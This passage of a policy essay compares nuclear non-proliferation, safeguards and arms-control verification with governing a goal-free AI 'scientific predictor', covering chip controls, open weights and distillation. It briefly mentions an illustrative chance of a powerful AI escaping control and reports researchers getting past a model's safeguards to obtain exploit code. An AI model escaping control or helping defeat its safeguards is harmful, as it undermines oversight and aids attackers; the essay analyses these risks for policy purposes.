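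### How a rival would see a scientific predictor

Suppose a country builds a scientific predictor that works exactly as its designers intend. The country may consider it a safe research tool because it has no goals and won't try to escape. A rival would worry less about loss of control, but would still have to ask how the country planned to use the predictions, because the predictor could estimate where submarines are likely to hide as well as whether a drug will work.

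This might do little to reassure the rival. Suppose, for illustration, that a powerful agent has a 20% chance of escaping control and that, if it doesn't, there is a 30% chance that its owner uses it to dominate others. The total danger to the rival is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%. A predictor that can't escape would reduce this to 30%. But an owner who trusts the predictor might use it more boldly. If that raised the chance of domination to 50%, the rival would be in more danger than it was with the agent.

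Inspectors could perhaps confirm that a predictor had no goals, but they would learn little about its owner's intentions. Kennedy had the same problem with the missiles in Cuba. A predictor makes the problem harder because it could serve hospitals and weapons designers on the same day. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspectors to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, but a predictor could be both. The owner could offer its rival equal access to the predictor, which would reduce the fear of domination but also help the rival develop its own weapons.

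MAIM might restrain governments, but it would not stop a small group that already has a copy of a finished predictor. The group has no large training project for anyone to sabotage, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Bombing the data centre where the predictor was trained would leave the copy intact. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain the superpowers, but they consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter and want to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. One of their main recommendations is that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

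## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Khan network: limiting the number of operators

Threats don't work on people who are willing to die or who expect to stay hidden, so governments also try to keep dangerous technologies from them. This has gone better with nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s. Bomb designs turned out to be fairly easy to work out, but the material for a bomb is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can count it. They couldn't count what a scientific predictor would supply, because it would be knowledge rather than material.

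### More operators, more risk

Suppose that N operators have a dangerous technology and that each has the same chance, q, of using it catastrophically in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does so is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 0.1%, the results are:

| Operators | Chance of at least one catastrophic use in a year |
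|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0.9% |
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

When there are few operators, the risk of catastrophe rises almost in proportion to their number. With a thousand, a catastrophe within the year is more likely than not, even though each operator is as careful as before.

Operators differ widely in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. When the individual chances are small, the total is roughly their sum, so eight states at 0.01% and one at 1% add up to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the one state. Keeping a technology from the most reckless candidate can therefore do more good than keeping it from ten careful ones. A rising number of operators is still a warning sign, because a technology that gets cheaper reaches groups that could not afford it before and that nobody has selected for caution.

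Operators also react to one another. An Indian nuclear attack would make a Pakistani one far more likely in the same week. If attacks cluster like this, fewer years contain a catastrophe than the formula predicts, but those years are worse. New operators can also make existing ones more dangerous. Nine states form 36 pairs that could get into a nuclear crisis, and 25 states form 300. Most pairs have no quarrel, but the risk could still grow faster than the formula predicts.

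### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that a slow increase in the number of nuclear states might make the world safer. He argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a leader who starts a conventional war may hope to win with few losses, but one who attacks a nuclear state risks his own cities, a danger that is easy to understand. Waltz expected this danger to make new nuclear states cautious, as it had the old ones.

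Waltz's argument shows that the formula leaves out the wars that nuclear weapons prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have a 2% chance each year of a conventional war that would kill a million people, or 20,000 expected deaths a year. If both get nuclear weapons, the chance of such a war falls to 0.5%, but they now also have a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear war. If the nuclear war would kill 10 million people, expected deaths fall to 15,000 a year and Waltz is right. If it would kill 20 million, they rise to 25,000. The answer also depends on the small probabilities, which nobody can measure.

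Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the false alarms, replied to Waltz in a book they wrote together in 1995. He argued that the military organisations that handle the weapons have their own routines and interests, which a rational leader may not control. A new nuclear state may also have a weak civilian government and little money for locks on its weapons. If its arsenal is small enough for a neighbour to destroy in one attack, the state has a reason to launch early.

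India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war in Kashmir the next year. In May 2025 they fought again for several days, and India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Nuclear weapons did not prevent either conflict, though Waltz's supporters can point out that both stopped well short of nuclear use. Every such conflict creates another opportunity for the mistakes that Sagan describes.

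Waltz was writing about states, which have cities to lose in a retaliatory strike. Even if his argument holds for a tenth nuclear state, there is little reason to extend it to a thousand private users of a dangerous AI.

### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty

In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan that would have left no country with nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, nations would have handed the technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first.

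The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians in Hatz's review blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she also reviews, find that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its research while American scientists kept what they had learned. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to similarly distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

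The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, but they promised not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, members could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and expect help in doing so. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

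The treaty is more obviously unequal than Baruch's plan, yet it has worked much better. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute this to the fact that by the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither could hope to keep the bomb for itself, and both gained from stopping everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the leading AI powers will make a similar bargain until they agree on what a stable balance between them would look like.

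### How inspectors count material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks these promises through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections that should reveal whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The basic sum is the one a shopkeeper does at stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 50. It should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, then 8 kilograms are missing. The IAEA calls that amount a significant quantity, roughly enough to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors also install cameras and seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

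No plant can measure its stock perfectly. A plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could have records that were off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if no one had stolen any. Few plants handle that much, and inspectors have other ways to notice a theft, but at a plant of this size they can't rule one out by accounting alone.

Accounting also covers only the material that a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had secretly been trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report much more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors can also take dust samples, which may contain traces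 of enrichment long after the work has stopped. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and a state that plans to cheat has a reason not to sign.

### Nine states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world in the 1970s in which 15 to 25 states had nuclear weapons. Four states had them at the time, and nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. If every state had the 0.1% yearly risk from the table, the total would be 0.9% with nine states, compared with 2.5% with 25.

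The treaty is only one reason so few states have nuclear weapons. American promises of protection persuaded several allies that they could do without a bomb, Washington put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes, and many states never wanted one. But inspections probably helped in those cases too, because a government can more easily give up a weapon if inspectors are checking that its neighbours have done the same.

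The treaty had weakened by 2026. At that year's review conference, normally held every five years, members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Their obligations still apply, but the repeated failures suggest that they no longer agree on whether each side is keeping its part of the bargain. France also announced that it would enlarge its arsenal, and Perry World House sees no sign that North Korea wants to slow its work on missiles and other delivery systems.

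Iran is the most urgent case. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025. As of November 2026, according to Perry World House, their efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away the programme had not succeeded. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The strikes damaged the plants but also led Iran to restrict inspections, so the agency could no longer confirm where the uranium was. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project might likewise lose whatever access its inspectors had.

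### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began testing how much protection secrecy gave. It hired new physics PhDs who knew nothing about weapons work and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper and the laboratory told them the likely result. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts found credible. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

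Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment tested only the design work. The physicists were also talented, and a real new nuclear state would not have had Livermore's staff to answer its questions. Still, if a few beginners needed only about three years, a government with hundreds of scientists could hardly have lacked a design for long.

A scientific predictor could do for any user what the laboratory did for these physicists, and probably do it better. For nuclear weapons, though, it would mostly help with the easier half of the problem. The exercise assumed that the imaginary country already had its plutonium or enriched uranium, and real countries have spent most of their time and money on getting these materials.

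### What Khan sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the scarcity of material by learning how to make it. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which saved the country years of work. From the late 1980s he and a network of middlemen sold designs, parts and complete centrifuges to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

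In October 2003, American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Export controls had missed much of the trade, partly because many parts also had ordinary industrial uses.

The customers' results differed widely. Libya bought a bomb design as well as centrifuges, but never got enough machines working to produce material for a weapon. Iran got its first designs from the network in 1987 and needed about twenty years to enrich uranium on a significant scale. North Korea made the plutonium for its first test in a reactor, without needing centrifuges.

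Scarce material has therefore limited the spread of nuclear weapons more than secrecy has. Secrecy was valuable for protecting one kind of knowledge, how to build enrichment machines, but even a buyer with drawings and parts could fail for lack of experience. A predictor that answered an engineer's questions every day might supply some of that experience, so it could contribute to nuclear proliferation too. But the buyer would still need uranium, a factory and several years, during which foreign intelligence services might discover the work.

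### Chips as the enriched uranium of AI

Companies that train the most capable AI models also depend on scarce chips. Andrea Miotti points out in Persuasion that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Most of the designs come from Nvidia in the United States. The data centres are also hard to hide, since they use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images.

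Other researchers think the comparison with uranium is misleading. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. Strict controls would also cost more than they do for uranium, because AI has uses across the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

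Better algorithms weaken chip controls as well. Suppose that every year they halve the computing power needed for a given result. A model that takes 8,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in three years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink nearly that fast. Miotti largely accepts this. He thinks that within a few years, building superintelligence might take so little hardware that monitoring becomes impossible, which is one reason he wants a ban soon.

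China's progress gives a rough idea of how long the controls can delay a competitor. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a United Nations report that gives the United States 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, or five to one. The American advantage is large by either measure, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American nuclear test.

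Stricter controls might lengthen the lag, given 80,000 Hours' argument that China could not have kept up without American help. The United States tightened its rules on advanced chips again in November 2026. According to Mint, advocates of tighter restrictions may use a suspected Chinese intelligence operation involving Nvidia to support their case, although Nvidia's board says it has no reason to think the affair compromised national security.

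### One maker and a million holders

Chip controls limit who can train a model, but they do much less to limit who can use a finished one. A nuclear state needs material for every bomb, so the number of states with weapons has stayed close to the number that can produce the material. If an AI company publishes a model's weights, a million people can have copies. With a million operators, the yearly risk of a catastrophe stays below 1% only if each operator has less than about a one in 100 million chance of causing one that year.

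A company can make this decision on its own, whereas no private company has ever been able to create a million nuclear-armed states. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules.

Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so China's lag of six and a half months is also a rough estimate of how far open models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at about three months. On either estimate, restrictions on the world's best predictor might protect its abilities for less than a year before people could download something similar.

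Chinese companies have recently become more careful. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The proposal might also restrict overseas use of models that officials consider world-leading.

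Beijing's interest resembles that of the superpowers in the 1960s, because a country that can build the strongest models has reason to keep them from everyone else. If the draft becomes law, China and the United States might find it easier to cooperate against the spread of dangerous models than to limit their own. But neither government can recall weights that are already public. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

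A rival may not need a model's weights to copy it. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were copying American models through distillation (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. Plutonium production has no equivalent, but a company that sells a predictor's answers also sells material for training an imitation. The imitation might not be honest or free of goals, because those properties are supposed to come from how Bengio and colleagues train the original.

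### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to a finished model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would turn off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, explained that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

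LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that American export controls had until then covered chips and chipmaking tools. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known case of the US using export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code to exploit one. Anthropic reports in its later post that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers could check it. If it is correct, the suspension denied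 hackers very little, because they could have used Kimi K2.7 instead.

The government relented in stages. On 26 June it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to let the government test future models before release. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

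A government can cut off access to an AI model that runs on the company's computers, but a supplier can't cut off access to a bomb it has already handed over. Still, nationality was a strange way to choose who should lose access to a model. The NPT can sort operators by country because they are states, whereas the operators of an AI model are mostly individuals. Under the literal terms of the order, an American criminal could have kept his account while a Canadian hospital lost its access.

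### Checking an agreement on AI

Countries that agreed to limit AI would want to know whether the others were complying, and researchers have looked to nuclear inspections for ideas since at least *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of inspection. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. Arms control inspectors check whether one state is keeping a promise to another, such as a limit on missiles. An agency that monitored data centres around the world would resemble the IAEA, while a limit on training runs between the United States and China would be more like New START.

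In both kinds of nuclear verification, Panda and McKeon think politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty that both sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

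Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing, and let the other side monitor it. An inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how busy they are and how they exchange data. The inspector could use the same information to work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret military work. The inspected country would therefore want to share less. That would leave more doubt about whether it was cheating, and the other side would demand more access. Daley fears that AI will make this cycle worse, because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data.

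Cryptography might help confirm that a declared run stayed below the limit. According to an article in Lawfare, one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result was correct without revealing the data. This would work only for chips that the inspectors knew about, much as IAEA accounting in Iraq covered only declared material. Each government would also still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept, which Daley sees as a political decision.

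Timing is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear material. If 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, somebody still has to turn them into a weapon, and governments may have time to react. Once a country has finished training a model, it can copy the weights to a secret location. Daley concludes that discovering a forbidden run at that stage is too late to serve as a warning, so monitoring has to happen during training. Even that monitoring could miss some abilities, because a model can gain new ones without further training if its owner gives it more computing time for each answer.

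Inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a power station or for a bomb, but weapons designers could use the same predictor that hospitals use, unmodified. A limit on computing power could restrict how capable the predictor becomes, but it would not restrict what its owner asks it.

### Where a physical bottleneck would remain

If knowledge becomes cheap, the number of people who can cause a disaster will depend on what else they need.

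| Harm | What somebody needs besides knowledge | What governments can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and usually a large industrial programme | The material and most of the equipment |
| Chemical attack | Ingredients and a workshop | The ingredients on existing control lists |
| Biological attack | A laboratory, biological material and practical skill | Some supplies, such as DNA made to order |
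| Cyberattack | A computer | Very little |

Nuclear weapons would stay the hardest to get. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, points out that even with free expert advice, a buyer would still have to pay for the physical work of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case, because governments already monitor the main ingredients of nerve agents, but an AI might suggest substances they don't monitor.

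Biological weapons worry many researchers more, because a small group can afford a basic laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money in the 1990s and tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax, but its members didn't understand the organisms well enough and both attempts failed. A predictor might have corrected some of their mistakes. It would have helped less with laboratory technique, which was a separate obstacle for the novices in the 2026 trial.

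To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that a million people have a copy of a predictor and that ten of them want to commit mass murder. If the materials are so hard to get that each of the ten has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the total risk for that year is about 0.1%. If knowledge was the main obstacle and the predictor raises each one's chance to 1 in 20, the total is about 40%, even though the predictor and the number of copies are the same.

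Governments could make materials that are now easy to get somewhat harder to obtain. A company that makes DNA to order can check who its customers are and what they are buying, and this check would work however many copies of the predictor existed. But buyers could evade it, as Khan's middlemen evaded the controls on centrifuge parts for more than fifteen years.

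## What the cases share, and what critics say about the comparison

In all the nuclear cases the weapons had no goals, and the danger depended on what people believed, wanted or had the authority to do. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts nuclear security, which depends on controlling people, with AI safety, which also requires controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers. A scientific predictor that worked as designed would remove this difference, because only its users would need controlling. But the nuclear remedies also relied on conditions that a predictor might not meet.

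### The conditions behind the nuclear remedies

| Condition | Warheads | Predictor kept by a few guarded institutions | Predictor copied widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Yes, nine states | Partly: few owners, but perhaps many users | No |
| State ownership | Yes | Only if governments take the institutions over | No |
| Scarce material | Yes | Yes for training, which takes many advanced chips | Mostly no, because running a copy takes far fewer |
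| Visible use | Yes | No, but the owners can record every question | No |
| Attribution | Usually | Often, if the records are good | Rarely |
| A single destructive function | Yes | No | No |
| A shared memory of disaster | Yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No | No |

These conditions depend on one another, so counting the rows would be misleading. There are few nuclear states largely because the material is scarce, and attribution is easier because there are few suspects. A predictor's owners can make up for some missing conditions by keeping records and checking who their users are, but they would lose most of these advantages if somebody published the weights.

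Even a perfectly secured predictor would differ from a warhead, which has only a destructive function. Many dangerous questions to a predictor also have innocent uses, so someone who asks one can claim to be doing medical research.

The memory of Hiroshima probably did more to discourage leaders from using the bomb again than to produce treaties. The Baruch Plan failed when that memory was freshest, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 25 years after the bombing. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, and such a disaster would not guarantee an agreement.

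### Hatz's review of 43 works

Many researchers have looked for lessons in nuclear history despite these differences. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, then checked their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear field. She left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

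She sorted the 43 works into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic. They draw largely on nuclear power and other risky industries such as aviation. They recommend that developers prove in advance that their risks are below a set limit, report accidents and near misses, and pay for the harm they cause.

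Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and policy ideas. For example, MAIM's central concept comes from mutual assured destruction. In another reviewed work, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of nuclear arms races with one of patent races. They found that spending more on safety can increase the total risk, because developers then release less mature systems sooner. If a safety method halved the danger of each release but developers released systems three times as often, the total danger would rise by half.

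Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, describes how Soviet spies got past its security. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. The spies' success is also a warning for anyone who hopes to keep a predictor inside a few guarded institutions.

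The policy ideas come mostly from plans that failed, such as Baruch's. Hatz argues that this history makes similarly ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would have states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and jointly restrict non-members' access to what they need to build their own.

Hatz's selection rules make her conclusion less surprising. She included only works that engaged with nuclear history and drew recommendations from it, so the sample leans towards researchers who found the history useful. She discusses critics, and some of the 43 works are sceptical of copying nuclear institutions. But the review can't show whether the ideas inspired by the analogy would work. As she notes, there is only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it with different policies.

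### A general-purpose technology in private hands

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI and nuclear technology are more different than alike. Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, since a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade. But an AI that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The AI industry is also mostly private. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

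Horowitz and Kahn add that the value of nuclear weapons is close to all-or-nothing, because even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so a treaty has no single threshold to keep countries from crossing. This argument is convincing for rivalry between states but less so for misuse, because a predictor only has to be good enough to correct the mistakes in one group's project, and it would still be good enough after better models came out.

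Critics also doubt that helping people build weapons is a reason to control AI like a weapon, since more physics PhDs would help too and nobody regulates advanced degrees that way. But training a physicist takes years, and a physicist can refuse to help a murderer, or can call the police. Copying a predictor costs little, and whoever has the copy can run it without the filter.

The claim that a technology without goals can be catastrophic still holds, because the evidence for it comes from warheads and no fact about AI could refute it. The criticism does weaken the hope that nuclear remedies will transfer to AI, and it makes arguing from warheads to predictors harder. An arsenal is dangerous because it can destroy cities within an hour, and a general-purpose predictor lacks that ability. Anyone who thinks a predictor could be as dangerous has to explain which of its many uses could kill on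 that scale.

The objection about private ownership also applies more to the comparison with nuclear weapons than to one with nuclear power. Private companies run many American nuclear power stations under a public regulator. This is one reason the domestic safety recommendations in Hatz's review seem easier to transfer than arms control. The comparison with nuclear power is still limited, because a reactor stays where the regulator can inspect it.

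Klyman and Piliero would rather regulate conduct than try to contain the technology. They point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres without giving up any ships, and to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Rules like these could work for governments and for companies that governments can punish, but they would do little to stop an anonymous person who has downloaded a copy of the technology.

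### How successful the nuclear record is

A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, cited here from the Russian translation on the Azerbaijani news site Minval, argues that people who hold up nuclear governance as a model for AI credit it with successes that are still in dispute. Superpower pressure or the cost of a bomb often did more to stop a country than international institutions. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes because of the expense, and Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs after becoming democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure and got it. Even China and France, two of the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, joined it only in 1992.

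The essay also attributes much of the long period without nuclear war to luck, and its main example is the Cuban missile crisis. Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, includes in its headline the warning that luck can run out.

Some of the essay's history is too simple. It says that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, which overlooks the secret enrichment work that inspectors found there after the Gulf War. Correcting this would strengthen the essay's broader argument, because even force worked less well than the essay claims.

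This criticism strengthens the claim that goal-free technology can be catastrophic. If luck prevented a nuclear war, the arsenals were more dangerous than the absence of one suggests. To weaken the claim, a critic would have to show that nuclear weapons were never very dangerous, and the essay plainly does not take that view.

It does weaken the case for copying the remedies, but more for some than for others. Pressure from a superpower could still stop a government or a large company from building a dangerous predictor, because both have trade and alliances to lose. Cost would be less of a barrier as training got cheaper. Neither would offer much protection once the weights were public.

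The critics also disagree with one another. Klyman and Piliero write that the world prevented the use and spread of nuclear weapons, and they doubt that AI policy can do nearly as well. The Foreign Affairs essay questions whether nuclear policy was such a success. The evidence on proliferation supports a position between the two. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but institutions deserve only part of the credit.

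Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects to taking comfort from such comparisons. He writes that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and tend to choose stories that ended acceptably. The nuclear arms race is one of his examples, because people remember that it was managed. His warning applies to anyone who treats survival since 1945 as proof that the same methods will work again, but much less to someone who cites the arsenals as an example of danger.

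### The Manhattan Project and the race

Gibbons thinks analogies with the Manhattan Project are misdirecting US policy, and she wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a programme modelled on the project so that the country could win the race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described that race as "Manhattan Project 2". An executive order that November compared the urgency and ambition of the government's task to those of the original project, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

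The Manhattan Project is a poor argument for racing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium research could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be building them. The Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the American project continued. Gibbons notes that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret.

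Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched a history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they thought could wipe out humanity. He found that these reasons resemble the arguments AI developers make today, and he concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is possible. The resemblance is worrying, but one wartime project is weak evidence for such a confident prediction.

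It is hard to tell how much the slogan matters. Governments and companies have other reasons to race, including money and military power, and an official who already wants a race may find the Manhattan Project a convenient name for it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. That is almost the reverse of Tooze's complaint. The comparison can reassure one reader and frighten another into racing, depending on which part of the history they have in mind.

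This criticism does not weaken the claim about goal-free technology, because a comparison can be accurate and still have bad effects. It affects the remedies only indirectly, by making them harder to adopt. A government that believes the first country to build powerful AI will win everything has little reason to accept inspections or limits on training.

### The February 2026 roundtable

On 10 February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, brought together specialists in nuclear weapons and AI in Washington. The Federation reports three findings.

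The participants found the comparison informative but incomplete. Both technologies could do catastrophic harm and have attracted enormous investment (less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project and more than $400 billion for AI data centres). But governments developed the bomb, while companies lead in AI and answer to no international body. Several participants thought that talk of a new Manhattan Project obscures this difference, because the US government can't manage a technology through secrecy and direct control if it isn't the main builder.

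The summary also describes the risks of using nuclear weapons as certain and comparatively well understood, and the risks of AI as uncertain. "Certain" is fair for the direct deaths but too strong for the famine, given the dispute over soot.

The participants also found that the danger of AI inside nuclear forces varies widely with the task. They distinguished eight uses, from research and maintenance to planning and the direction of forces. They considered research one of the less risky uses, but thought advising leaders on a launch could be extremely dangerous. One panelist valued slowness because the time people take to consult and negotiate can keep a crisis from escalating. The report warns of "function creep", in which a tool introduced for a harmless job is gradually used for a more sensitive one. This could happen even with a predictor that has no goals, because officers who trusted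 its forecasts of pump failures might start asking it whether a radar echo was a missile.

The third finding was that institutions lag behind. Policymakers often know too little about AI to write precise rules, and developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in a crisis. Models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one, so participants wanted tests of the people and the AI working together.

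The report offers policy options that no participant necessarily endorses. They include explicit limits on AI in launch decisions, special tests for nuclear uses, and a preference for lower-risk applications. Participants doubted that anyone could create an AI equivalent of the whole nonproliferation system, so the report recommends building norms gradually. In a later podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. This makes sense for a predictor kept in a few guarded institutions, each subject to some country's law, but domestic governance is less helpful once a copy has crossed a border.

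In another paper for the participants, Ankit Panda asks whether AI could have a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. It would have to suit countries that have powerful AI, those that nearly have it and those with no prospect of it. A guarded predictor might make part of this easier. Its owners could share answers about crops and diseases without handing over the weights, whereas sharing nuclear technology can teach a country skills that help it build weapons. The recipients would still depend on the owners, who could cut them off at any time. They could also use the answers to train an imitation of the predictor.

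### What a predictor could do for defenders

A warhead can protect a country only by destroying something or threatening to. A predictor might help treat the injured, find a hidden laboratory or confirm that a rival has kept a promise, so the nuclear comparison leaves out part of a predictor's effect on safety.

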